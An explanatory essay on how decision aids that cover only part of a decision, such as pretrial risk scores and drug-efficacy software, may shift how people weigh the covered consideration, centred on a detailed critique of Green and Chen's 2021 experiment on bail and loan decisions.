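# How decision aids that cover only part of a decision can shift human judgement toward that part

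## What a partial decision aid is and how it could distort a choice

A partial decision aid is a tool that gives estimates or recommendations on some of the considerations a decision depends on and nothing on the rest. For example, a clinician choosing between two drugs for a patient may well have software that predicts how effective each drug will be but gives no information about what the drugs cost or whether the patient would put up with weekly injections. Efficacy is then the covered consideration, and cost and the patient's wishes are omitted considerations. The omitted considerations still matter just as much, but the clinician has to supply them herself.

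Many predictive tools in official use are partial decision aids. The best known are risk scores, which are numbers or categories, computed from records, that express how likely a specified bad outcome is. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions give judges one such score when they decide on release before trial. The usual defence is that such tools improve an official's predictions without changing how the official balances risk against liberty or fairness. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) traces this defence through policy documents and court rulings. The defence is an empirical claim that could be false, because seeing an accurate prediction might also make people give the predicted outcome more weight than they otherwise would, at the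 expense of whatever the tool leaves out.

The pretrial risk score that Imai and colleagues discuss estimates how likely rearrest is if the judge sets no cash bail, but not how likely it is if the judge does. The judge needs to know the difference between the two. For two defendants with the same high score, bail might prevent a new arrest in one case and make no difference in the other. The score also doesn't help the judge weigh the financial cost of detention and its ethical drawbacks.

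### The decision as a weighted sum

Decision analysts commonly write a choice of this kind as a weighted sum. Each consideration gets a weight, each option is scored on every consideration, and the option with the highest total of weight times score is chosen. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies*, a scoping review, found the weighted sum in 28.2% of the studies it covered, more than any other method of combining criteria.

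Each of the two drugs has a score from 0 to 10 for efficacy, cost and fit with the patient's wishes, and a higher cost score means a cheaper drug. After talking with the patient, the clinician gives efficacy a weight of 0.4, cost 0.2 and fit 0.4.

| | Efficacy (0.4) | Cost (0.2) | Fit with patient's wishes (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Drug B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 |

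Drug A works better, but drug B is the better choice because it is cheaper and suits the patient, and those advantages together outweigh A's two extra points of efficacy.

*Priority setting of health interventions* (Baltussen and Niessen, 2006) describes a weight as how much it is worth to move from the bottom of a scale to the top. The weights above therefore imply that going from 0 to 10 on efficacy is worth as much as going from 0 to 10 on fit, and twice as much as going from 0 to 10 on cost. This means that a weight has meaning only in relation to its scale. Suppose the software reported efficacy on a stretched scale, with the weaker of the two drugs at 0 and the stronger at 10. The full scale would now cover what used to be two points, so the clinician ought to cut the weight on efficacy to a fifth of its old value relative to the others. If she kept 0.4 out of habit, drug A would win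 by 6.4 to 4.4. The way the tool displays its estimate would have changed her choice even though her values were the same.

Baltussen and Niessen also show how using a single criterion can change a ranking. They score four health programmes from 0 to 100 on cost-effectiveness (weighted 40), severity of the disease (10), whether the disease mainly affects the poor (40), and age of the patients (10). Putting plaster on simple fractures costs $50 per year of healthy life gained and scores 100 on cost-effectiveness. Antiretroviral treatment for HIV costs $200 per year gained and scores 50. A planner who had only a cost-effectiveness tool would fund plastering ahead of antiretroviral treatment, but on all four criteria antiretroviral treatment totals 70 and plastering 48.

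Adding up weighted scores, as the model does, makes sense only under two conditions. How much one consideration matters must not depend on how an option scores on another, and a good score on one must be able to make up for a bad score on another. Some medical considerations do not meet these conditions. If drug A interacts dangerously with something the patient already takes, no efficacy score makes up for it, and the clinician should rule out A before adding up any scores.

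A real case resembles the example. *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Ghimpău, Timar and colleagues, 2026) reviews treatment choice in a blood cancer for which several drugs work very well. In a trial called CLL17, with 909 previously untreated patients, the share alive without progression after three years was 81.1% on one fixed course of two drugs, 79.4% on another and 81.0% on a single drug taken continuously. Because efficacy is almost equal, the choice depends on how long treatment lasts, its side effects, how much monitoring it needs and what the patient wants. Patients in one multinational survey strongly preferred treatment with an end date. A clinician who saw only 81.1% beside 79.4% on a screen would still see one treatment ranked above the other. The 55 original AI studies mapped in the review mostly concern diagnosis, prognosis or when treatment will become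 necessary, and rarely establish which regimen would do better for a given patient.

### Changing a belief and changing a weight

Before the clinician had the software, she might have guessed 7 for the efficacy of both drugs, which would make B the winner by 7.2 to 5.2. The software then scores A's efficacy at 8 and B's at 6. She believes it, and B's lead narrows from 2.0 to 1.2. The tool has changed only her beliefs about efficacy. This is the estimate effect, which is what people who build and buy such tools have in mind.

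Now suppose that with the efficacy scores on the screen, her weights for efficacy, cost and fit drift from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Drug A then wins by 6.8 to 6.4. This is a weight shift, because she still holds the same true scores for all three factors but efficacy counts for more in her decision. Each of the two changes can be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | Weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
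|---|---|---|
| Guesses 7 for both drugs | B wins, 7.2 to 5.2 | B wins, 7.1 to 6.1 |
| Believes the tool's 8 and 6 | B wins, 6.8 to 5.6 | A wins, 6.8 to 6.4 |

A wins only in the bottom right cell. Neither change reverses the choice alone, so a researcher who compared decisions with and without the tool and found that clinicians had moved to A could not tell from the decisions how much of the move came from new beliefs and how much from new weights. A weight shift does not always reverse the choice. If cost and fit keep their proportion of one to two, the weight on efficacy has to pass 0.625 before A overtakes B. The estimate effect can also reverse a choice for good reason, since at the original weights A should win if its lead on efficacy is more than five points.

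Officials use risk scores in many yes-or-no decisions, where the same distinction is between changing an official's estimate of the risk and changing the threshold for acting on it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who can release or jail a defendant. She incurs one loss if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and another if she releases someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear. She does best to release whenever the chance of a bad outcome is at or below the first loss divided by the sum of the two. If the losses are 1 and 3, the threshold is 25%. The model then adds a personal loss that the judge bears when she releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation and it goes wrong. If that loss is 2, the threshold falls to 1 in 6, or about 17%, for a defendant whom the algorithm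 recommends jailing. The judge would now jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 20%, although she would have released the same defendant, at the same estimated risk, without the recommendation.

Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial release and government loans also separated how people perceive risk from how perceived risk affects their decisions. There is some evidence that the weights people give to different considerations can shift quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study with 200 American adults, found that people who reasoned through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini shifted their priorities towards personal concerns, and that the shift had receded by the next task. Those chatbots were general conversation partners, so the study didn't test whether an aid that covers only part of a decision shifts the weights.

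### Better information deserves more influence

A good decision aid lets a person measure the consideration it covers more accurately, and she should then give that consideration more weight. The added weight is therefore not in itself a distortion, which is the main reason to be cautious in interpreting any experiment that finds people following a score.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that, across the pairs of drugs the clinician meets, the true difference in efficacy averages zero and has a variance of 1. She never sees the true difference. She sees a signal, which is the true difference plus random noise, and if both follow the familiar bell curve her best estimate is the signal multiplied by

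1 / (1 + variance of the noise).

With a noise variance of 3, roughly that of someone relying on an impression, the discount factor is 0.25, so a signal that A is two points better should lead her to believe that A is half a point better. With a noise variance of 1, the factor is 0.5, and the same signal should lead her to believe that A is one point better. Her response to the signal doubles, although the weight she puts on efficacy stays at 0.4. An observer who recorded only signals and choices might well report that she had come to care twice as much about efficacy.

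The same arithmetic limits what the defence can excuse. The discount factor rises towards 1 as the noise shrinks but never exceeds it, so each point of signalled difference can add at most 0.4 to the gap between the totals, and only when the measurement is perfect. A clinician who lets each point add 0.7 is giving the difference more weight than better information could justify, provided that her weight really was 0.4 to begin with. Most of the difficulty in the experiments comes from checking that condition, because researchers seldom have an independent measure of the weights.

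However, a well-built predictive model has often already discounted the raw signal, so its output is the best estimate. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, note that when a display gives the correct probability, the reader has no further updating to do. If the software works this way, the clinician is right to adopt the 8 and the 6 as they are. If it reports raw signals, she should pull the two figures closer together. Most users will not know which kind of software they have.

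The argument also applies to the considerations the aid omits. What the clinician learns about the patient's wishes in a short appointment is a noisy signal too, so she should discount it. Efficacy, which the software measures well, will then influence the choice more than the patient's wishes do, even though she weights the two equally. She is making no mistake given what she knows, but the balance of influence now depends on what somebody found convenient to measure. The remedy in that case is to measure the neglected consideration. Ghimpău and colleagues recommend this when they say that tools should ask patients what they value and should not infer it from age, sex or education.

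Hullman and colleagues define a decision problem as an uncertain state of the world, a signal about it, a set of possible actions and a rule that scores each action once the state is known. Under their test, a researcher can call a change in judgement a bias only if the experiment told participants enough for a perfectly rational agent to find the best decision, including how actions are scored. Of 39 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about human shortcomings, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. In their terms, a partial decision aid is a signal about part of the state, so it should change people's beliefs but not the scoring rule.

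In the choice between two drugs, the scoring rule is the set of weights, and nobody outside the consulting room gives it to the clinician. Showing that a tool changed the weights therefore does not show that the new ones are worse. The clinician may have neglected efficacy before, and the software may have corrected her. Calling the change a distortion requires a standard for the weights that does not depend on the tool, such as the patient's stated preferences or, for a judge, the legal purpose of a bail decision. Even without such a standard, it would be useful to know that a tool changes the weights. If it changes how thousands of officials balance risk against liberty, it has changed policy without anyone deciding to do so.

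### Automation bias and poor stand-in targets

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. For example, a patient's chart might show that an earlier course of drug A did no good, but the software has no access to the chart and the clinician accepts its efficacy score of 8 anyway. She now has a false belief about efficacy, but the weight she gives to each factor hasn't changed, and she still picks B, by 6.8 to 5.6. In a weight shift, by contrast, the output is accurate and she is right to believe it, but she then gives efficacy too much weight and makes the wrong choice.

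The usual measure of automation bias would miss this kind of weight shift. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, describes a measure from a 2012 review that counts how often a person abandons a correct judgement for an incorrect one from the system. If the system is never incorrect, the count is zero, however little weight the person gives to cost and the patient's wishes. The two problems overlap when people read a high risk score as advice to intervene, which Imai and colleagues say they often do. They are then accepting the output as an answer to a question the tool never addressed. In the weighted sum, this amounts to weights of 1, 0 and 0, and drug A wins by 8 to 6.

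A tool can also go wrong because its developers trained it on a poor proxy for the outcome they cared about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined software that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The software predicted the cost of care instead of illness. Because Black patients had less access to care and cost less, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of problem target variable bias, a systematic gap between the outcome that matters to the people deciding and the label available in the data. For example, a drug tool trained on repeat prescriptions as a proxy for efficacy might give A an 8 when its true efficacy is lower.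 Training on a better outcome would fix that estimate, but it would not prevent a weight shift, which even a flawless predictor of efficacy could produce.

Omitted payoff bias is different from a weight shift, though the terms sound similar. It occurs when a tool targets one of several objectives and performs worse on the objectives taken together than its test results on that one suggested. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of child welfare, where staff may want to reduce both immediate danger to a child and the long-term risk of neglect, and a tool may address only one of them. The bias concerns how well the tool serves the whole purpose, so it can exist even if staff keep giving each objective the same weight.

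### Why a weight shift might happen

A partial aid could plausibly distort a choice for four reasons. First, it may draw attention to the consideration it covers. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* observes that predictive models and decision aids can affect which information becomes visible in a consultation, and Green and Chen cite earlier findings that prompting people to think about risk makes them avoid it. Second, numbers are easy to compare, so a score of 8 against 6 may settle a choice that a statement such as "she would rather not have injections" would leave open. Researchers call this tendency quantification fixation. Third, people may assume that whoever built the tool included what matters. In *DISCERN* (2024), a study of decision-support tables for managers, the risk was that staff would think the manager had dismissed any cost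 missing from the table. Fourth, a choice that agrees with the tool is easier to justify afterwards. McLaughlin and Spiess point to audits and the fear of blame in this context.

These causes can operate together, but they would not all affect people in the same settings. Attention and ease of comparison should affect a clinician working alone as much as anyone. Ease of justification matters only when people may have to explain their choice to someone, and an anonymous volunteer in an online experiment does not have to.

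## An experiment on pretrial release and government loans

Green and Chen designed their 2021 experiment to distinguish an estimate effect from a weight shift. Earlier sentencing experiments with law students and judges could not do this because they only compared decisions made with and without a risk score. Green and Chen recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who were anonymous and would never have to defend their choices.

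Each of the 2,140 participants played the role of an official in one of two settings. In the pretrial setting, 1,040 people considered defendants charged with felonies. Detention reduces the risk that a defendant will miss trial or commit a crime before it, but it takes away the defendant's liberty, makes it harder to prepare a proper defence and causes hardship for the family. In the loans setting, 1,100 people considered applications for government home improvement loans. These programmes exist to help people who cannot get an affordable loan from a bank, so officials have to weigh the risk of default against equity, economic development and stable neighbourhoods. Green and Chen knew of no government that used a risk score for these loans, though agencies do use scores to allocate other kinds of help.

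### The scores and the four groups

Green and Chen built both scores themselves. They trained one model on the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts in large American counties had released before trial, of whom 29.8% had missed court or been arrested again. They trained the other on 45,218 home improvement loans made through Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, of which 16.8% had ended in default. The models were only moderately accurate, about as accurate as scores in actual use. Given one defendant who violated the terms of release and one who did not, the pretrial model would rank the violator as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure for the loan model was 69%.

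The risk score appeared as a percentage, in steps of ten, with no advice on what to do about it. It was a clear example of a partial decision aid because it covered only risk. Participants had to supply the other considerations from their own values and a short tutorial that explained the competing aims.

Within each setting, Green and Chen split participants at random in two ways (a 2x2 design). Half saw the score beside a written profile of each defendant or applicant, and half saw only the profile. Separately, a quarter predicted the risk on a scale from 0% to 100%, while the other three-quarters decided whether to detain or release the defendant, or to reject or approve the loan. All four groups worked on the same 300 defendants or the same 300 applicants. Each participant predicted the risk for 40 of them or made decisions about 30.

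Everyone earned $3. Predictors could earn up to $1 more for accuracy under the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. On average, people score best under this rule when they report what they believe. Deciders received no such bonus.

### Why different people predicted and decided

To find out whether the weight a decider gives to risk has changed, a researcher needs to know how much risk she perceived. Green and Chen accept that asking her would give the most accurate measure, but the question would make her think about risk, even if she had not seen the score. If a score works by drawing attention to risk, asking would therefore expose the comparison group to part of the treatment.

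Green and Chen therefore used the predictors' answers to estimate the risk that the deciders perceived. For each defendant, they averaged the predictions made without the score and treated that average as the risk perceived by anyone who decided about him without it. They did the same for predictions and decisions made with the score. Each average is based on about 18 predictions.

Suppose that predictors put a defendant's risk at 45% without the score and at 35% with it. The analysis then uses 35% as the belief of a decider who saw the score, although her own belief was not measured. If deciders with the score still detain him just as often as those without it, the analysis implies that the score made them more cautious, because they detain him at the same rate despite believing him to be safer. This inference depends on the score having changed the deciders' beliefs as it changed the predictors'.

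### Better predictions, but no fewer loan rejections

The scores improved predictions in both settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average quality of predictions rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants. The gain was larger for loan applicants, whose risk people had greatly overestimated. People put the average applicant's risk of default at 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it, while 15.3% of the 300 applicants had actually defaulted. For defendants, the average estimate fell only from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the actual violation rate was 36.0%.

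The deciders' behaviour only partly matched this. Those who saw the score detained slightly fewer defendants (42.1% against 44.5%), and their decisions agreed with the eventual outcome a little more often (58.4% against 56.7%). Green and Chen put this "accuracy" in quotation marks because a decision to release someone is not a forecast that the person will stay out of trouble. In the loans setting, predictors with the score thought the applicants far safer than those without it did, but deciders rejected about as many applicants with the score as without it (23.1% against 22.1%, a difference small enough to be chance). The deciders' "accuracy" was lower with the score, at 70.5% against 72.2%.

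### The regression

Green and Chen then modelled each decision as a function of perceived risk. They used a logistic regression, which works with log-odds. If the chance of detention is p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so that zero means an even chance. For the pretrial setting they estimated

log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r − 1.14s + 0.27rs

Here r is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, and s is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for those who did not. The model also allows for some participants being harsher than others and some defendants attracting harsher treatment. If the score had affected decisions only by changing perceived risk, the two terms containing s would have been close to zero, but neither was. The log-odds were −2.74 + 0.60r without the score and −3.88 + 0.87r with it.

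For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% (r = 3), the log-odds of detention are −0.94 without the score, a 28% chance, and −1.27 with it, a 22% chance. For a defendant at 60%, the score raises the log-odds from 0.86 to 1.34 and the chance of detention from 70% to 79%. The two lines cross where 0.27r = 1.14, at a perceived risk of about 42%. For the same perceived risk, the score made participants more lenient below that level and harsher above it.

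Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The perceived risk at which detention became as likely as release barely changed, from about 46% to 45%. The score therefore made participants' decisions follow perceived risk more closely without making them more cautious overall.

The score had a different effect in the loans setting. The log-odds of rejection were −4.15 + 0.60r without the score and −3.41 + 0.65r with it. The score raised the intercept but barely changed the slope, and the slope difference of 0.05 is no larger than its standard error. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. Rejection became as likely as approval at a perceived risk of about 69% without the score and 52% with it. This resembles the lowered threshold of the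 judge who fears blame, although nobody was in a position to blame these participants.

| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, score shown | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people may already have a strong tendency to think about risk when judging a criminal defendant, so a score amplifies that tendency, whereas in a loan decision the score introduces a concern that was weaker before.

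### What the shift did to outcomes

To measure how much the change in decision-making mattered, Green and Chen simulated a case that the experiment did not contain, in which people use the score to update their beliefs but turn those beliefs into decisions exactly as they did without it. They fitted models of how participants predicted and decided, with and without the score, and applied them to 4,375 defendants and 4,231 loan applicants from their data who had not appeared in the experiment. They simulated the decisions 1,000 times for each combination of prediction and decision models.

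In the loans setting, better beliefs alone would have cut the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulation also included the change in decision-making, the rate was 23.2%. About eight in every hundred applicants were therefore denied a loan that they would have received if the score had changed only beliefs. Better beliefs alone would have raised "accuracy" from 70.8% to 75.6%, but with both changes it was 70.7%.

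Much of what the shift did in the pretrial simulation looks like an improvement. Better beliefs alone would have left detention rates and "accuracy" about where they were. The change in decision-making raised "accuracy" from 57.7% to 60.4% and lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. Because the drop was larger for white defendants, the gap between the two detention rates widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points, which is the 1.9-point increase in racial disparity that Green and Chen attribute to the shift. A reader could reasonably prefer having the score if they care most about the number of people in jail, or not having it if they care most about equal treatment.

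The very small P-values overstate the certainty of these figures. Each run drew new decisions from the same fitted models, so the spread across runs doesn't include uncertainty about the models themselves. The decision models also let the score change how participants treated Black and white defendants at the same perceived risk, so the 1.9 points may include that effect as well as a steeper response to risk.

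Participants did not notice any of this. In a survey after the task, those who had seen the score supported basing decisions on risk less than those who had not. Green and Chen also asked all participants to divide 100 points among the aims that should guide such decisions. In the pretrial setting, participants gave incapacitation (preventing crime by keeping someone locked up) 30.9 points without the score and 29.9 with it, and gave freedom 25.8 and 26.7. In the loans setting, they gave the likelihood of repayment 41.0 and 39.3. None of these differences was statistically significant.

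Green and Chen take this to mean that people were unaware of their own shift, which would make the effect hard for an institution to detect by asking its staff. Another possibility is that the regression did not really measure people's weights. The survey was the only part of the experiment that asked about them directly, and the weights people reported did not change. People often misjudge what drives their choices, so the survey cannot overturn the regression, but it is a reason to examine the regression closely.

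### Could better-aligned estimates explain the pretrial result?

The steeper pretrial slope could have another explanation, because Green and Chen measured perceived risk indirectly. Their average hides a lot of disagreement. Predictions about a single defendant had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so when the average was 30%, many people thought the risk was 50% or 10%. If showing everyone the same number brings their estimates closer together, decisions will follow the average more closely even if people don't change how much weight they give to risk.

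A simplified example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that deciders detain a defendant when they estimate the risk at above 45%, and that their estimates for each defendant follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 22 points. They then detain about 25% of defendants whose average estimate is 30%, and 75% of those whose average is 60%. If the score narrows the standard deviation to 17 points and the threshold stays the same, these figures become 19% and 81%. Green and Chen measured a similar pattern, with a fall of about 6 points at 30% and a rise of about 9 points at 60%.

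The case is too simple in one respect, because some of the 22 points come from people who are generally gloomier, and the regression already accounts for how harsh or mild each participant is. Whether the rest is enough depends on how much the score narrowed the spread, but Green and Chen report only one average spread, without separating the groups with and without the score.

In their appendix, they consider a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates, and give three arguments against it. First, participants who saw the score reported no more confidence than those who did not. Second, rejections in the loans setting rose at every level of risk, which confidence cannot explain, since someone surer that an applicant will repay has less reason to reject him. Third, they argue that even if confidence did explain the pretrial result, it would have the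 same effect as giving risk more weight, because risk would still decide more cases.

The evidence on confidence is useful, but it does not show whether people agree more, because their estimates can move closer together while their confidence stays the same. The last reply is weaker because it treats an increase in the influence of risk as an increase in the weight people give it, although better information can increase the influence without changing the weight.

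The reply about loans is correct. Narrower disagreement would have reduced rejections among applicants whose average risk lay well below the threshold, which is nearly all of them, but the regression showed an increase. Narrower disagreement therefore cannot explain the loans result. It could still explain the pretrial result, because the two settings need not have the same cause. Green and Chen's own account already gives the score a different effect in each setting, a steeper slope for defendants and a lower threshold for loans.

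### Could deciders have taken less notice of the score?

The loans result may have a separate explanation in how participants were paid. Predictors could earn money by using the score well, whereas deciders earned the same whatever they did. If deciders paid less attention to the score, their beliefs would have stayed closer to the pessimistic ones that people held without it, and the analysis would have overestimated their optimism.

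If deciders had ignored the score completely, their rejection rate would not have changed, and their average belief would have stayed at 38.5%, going by the unaided predictors. The analysis would still have assigned them the aided predictors' 24.3%, which is 1.42 units lower. To reconcile unchanged decisions with that lower belief, the regression would have had to add 0.60 × 1.42, or about 0.85, to the log-odds of rejection. Green and Chen estimated a shift of 0.74 + 0.05 × 2.43, or about 0.86, at a perceived risk of 24.3%. On these averages, an ignored score would have produced a shift about as large as the whole measured one.

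In their appendix, Green and Chen reject the idea that predictors and deciders held different beliefs. The score lowered the perceived risk of 92.3% of the applicants. Of these, 52.0% had a lower rejection rate when deciders saw the score, and almost all the rest had a higher one. Green and Chen argue that different beliefs could explain this only if the score had lowered predictors' estimates for nearly half the applicants while raising deciders' estimates for the same people, which they consider implausible. But chance could produce the split without such opposite movements. Each applicant received only about 41 decisions with the score and 41 without. With rejection rates near 22%, an applicant's two rates would typically differ by about 9 percentage points by chance alone. If deciders had ignored the score, rejection rates would therefore have risen for about as many applicants as they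 fell, which is close to the observed split of 52 to 48.

Green and Chen's comparison across applicants is better evidence against the extreme version. For each applicant, they compared how much the score changed perceived risk with how much it changed the rejection rate. Where perceived risk fell by 10 points more, the rejection rate fell by about 4 points more. This relationship should not have appeared if deciders had ignored the score. Its strength is also roughly what one would expect if people took in the score and weighted risk as before, because in the simulation a fall of about 14 points in perceived risk corresponded to a 7.3-point fall in the rejection rate.

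Deciders did not lower their rejections across the board. The same comparison implies that they would have rejected an applicant whose perceived risk had not changed about 7 points more often when the score was on the screen. Green and Chen's reading is that the score made people more averse to risk. Another is that deciders used the score to sort applicants into better and worse while still feeling that about one in five deserves refusal. A participant who sees mostly scores of 10%, 20% and 30% may come to find 40% alarming, even though they would have guessed 40% for an ordinary applicant before seeing the scores. On this second reading, the amount of risk it takes to lose a loan would still change, but the change would come from the scale on which the tool displays risk, and a different display might remove it.

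Less attention to the score does not explain the pretrial result as easily. The score barely changed the average belief there, so people who ignored it would have held about the same belief on average as people who used it, with no large difference that could have distorted the analysis.

Green and Chen consider two other explanations. The score might have added random noise to decisions, but noise would not have consistently reduced detention or made changes in decisions follow changes in perceived risk. Or the score might have changed how people saw the other considerations, for instance by making a home improvement loan seem less valuable. They think an estimate of default risk is unlikely to do this strongly enough to cancel so large a fall in perceived risk, and add that the practical effect would be much the same.

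The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a score changed decisions in ways that the average change in predictions does not explain. It gives weaker evidence that the cause was the weight people put on risk. Researchers could test this further by asking deciders to estimate the risk for a few new profiles after their last decision, when the question can no longer influence what they decide. If deciders' estimates matched the predictors', the case for a weight shift would be much stronger.

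### Can the shift be called a bias?

Green and Chen describe the shifts as potentially harmful and unjust. Hullman and colleagues hold that an experiment can support that kind of judgement only if participants knew enough to work out the best response. A dry day does not show that someone was wrong to carry an umbrella. Whether she chose well depends on the probability of rain she was given and how bad it would be to get wet, and researchers cannot fault her choice if they never told her how they would score the outcomes.

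To pass the review, a study needed an uncertain outcome that researchers could check, enough information for participants about how the display relates to that outcome, and a rule that scores every possible response. Ten of the 39 studies passed, according to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), an earlier version of the paper. Seven of the 10 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three did so in only some. Fourteen of the 39 paid everyone a flat amount regardless of their answers.

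When a study does pass, researchers can ask where a poor decision went wrong. A person may start with mistaken beliefs about how common the outcome is, misread the display, revise her beliefs incorrectly after reading it, or choose the wrong action given her new beliefs. A harmful weight shift would be a failure at the last step.

The sample did not include the 2021 experiment, but it did include a pretrial experiment from Green and Chen's 2019 paper, *Disparate Interactions*. Hullman and colleagues judged that experiment well defined. Their standard gives a mixed result for the 2021 experiment. Predictors were scored with the Brier score, which also measured the quality of their predictions, so the claim that the risk score improved predictions is sound. Deciders were paid a flat $3. The coding guide treats flat pay as a clear rule, but under it detaining everyone earns as much as releasing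 everyone, so no decision can be wrong. The task did not tell participants how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed court date.

The main finding still stands. Hullman and colleagues accept that random assignment lets researchers conclude that a tool caused a change in decisions, even when the problem is loosely specified. In that case, though, researchers cannot conclude that people decided worse with the tool, or worse without it. So the experiment supports the claim that the score changed how decisions relate to perceived risk, but does not by itself support the claim that the score biased people. Green and Chen object that the shift would change policy without public deliberation, and one can accept this objection without thinking that the participants made a mistake.

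The stricter standard is hard to meet here. If Green and Chen had told participants exactly how to weigh a missed court date against a needless detention, they would have set the weights they wanted to observe. The experiment would then have tested participants' arithmetic more than their values.

Hullman and colleagues mention that researchers could get round this by running two studies. The first would find out how people in a given setting value the different outcomes, without judging them. The second would give those values to new participants as the rule for the task and test whether a partial decision aid pulls them away from it. Any departure could then count as an error, because the participants would have been told how to weigh the outcomes. The second study would also show whether a score can override explicitly stated weights, such as those a statute gives a judge.

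Hullman and colleagues also warn against assuming that people bring their everyday goals into an experiment. They give the example of someone who checks flight details because they need to arrive in time for an important event, a motive that no study payment reproduces. Similarly, a participant's decision to detain a defendant in the experiment doesn't keep anyone from a job or a child, so the participant may give liberty less weight than a judge would, with or without a score. Flat pay adds to this concern because participants' only reason to balance the aims carefully was their interest in the task.

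### Lay participants, repeat trials and later research

The participants were not judges or loan officers, nor were they a cross-section of the public. Over 80% had a college degree, and most were white, male or both. They rated their own familiarity with criminal justice at 5.1 out of 7, but this is little evidence of whether they had ever seen a bail hearing. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) cautions that findings from such recruits may not carry over to high-stakes work, because they do not represent experts and usually make only predictions. The second reason applies less to Green and Chen's participants, who made decisions, though hypothetical ones.

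Green and Chen defend the use of lay people on two grounds. First, judges and financial professionals show many of the same framing and priming effects as everyone else, and financial professionals show some of them more strongly. Second, earlier laboratory studies of risk scores with lay people found racial patterns similar to those researchers have observed among judges, before or since. Green and Chen concede that professional identity and a wish for autonomy could make experts respond differently, and they present lay experiments as a cheap test that should come before trials with practitioners.

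The results for defendants seem to be stable over time. Green and Chen ran a trial version in December 2019 with 240 people and repeated it in May 2020 with 250, using the same 100 defendants, to check that the pandemic had not changed people's behaviour. The detention rates for individual defendants correlated at 0.97 across the two trials, and the relationship between perceived risk and detention did not differ measurably. This makes it less likely that the results were due to chance, but it cannot settle the doubts about beliefs, because any fault in the design would affect both trials. The repeat also did not cover loans.

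Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or re-analysis of the 2021 experiment by December 2026. A re-analysis with some of the newer methods would be limited by the same missing information. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed three other experiments on AI advice and divided participants' losses into those from following the AI too often or too seldom and those from following it in the wrong cases. Their method needs a payoff for each decision and each person's own answer before seeing the advice, and Green and Chen's data include neither.

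Most later work has taken other approaches. In the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, preferences change because departing from a recommendation has a downside for the decision-maker. Green and Chen's score made no recommendation, and nobody penalised participants for ignoring it. If their finding reflects a change in how participants weighed the factors, something else must have caused it, such as attention.

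Some field research now studies real judges, but it remains scarce. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that many of the laboratory and observational studies of these tools concern criminal justice, but very few experiments do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses one such trial to ask whether a pretrial tool's recommendations help judges classify arrestees correctly, and Imai and colleagues use another, in Utah, to evaluate and improve the same tool. These trials observe decisions with real consequences, which Green and Chen could not. But a judge's decision comes with no separate record of how much risk she saw in the defendant, so the problem that led Green and Chen to recruit a second group of people remains.

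## Judges who see a risk score when sentencing or setting bail

Unlike the volunteers in Green and Chen's experiment, judges have legal training, hear from both sides, follow rules about which considerations count, and may have to answer publicly for their decisions. These differences could protect them from shifting weight toward what the score measures, or the pressure to justify themselves could make that shift more likely.

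When sentencing, a judge looks back at the crime to decide how much blame the offender deserves, and forward to estimate whether he will commit another. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) cites a survey in which eight in ten judges thought both should count. A risk score covers only the likelihood of another crime, not blame.

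Risk scores have official backing in American sentencing. *Assessing Risk* (2019) reports that the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, endorsed considering risk and urged courts to identify lower-risk defendants for reduced or alternative sentences. *Punishing Risk* (2018) finds that supporters defend risk scores in the usual way, by implying that the scores do not change the role of prediction in sentencing.

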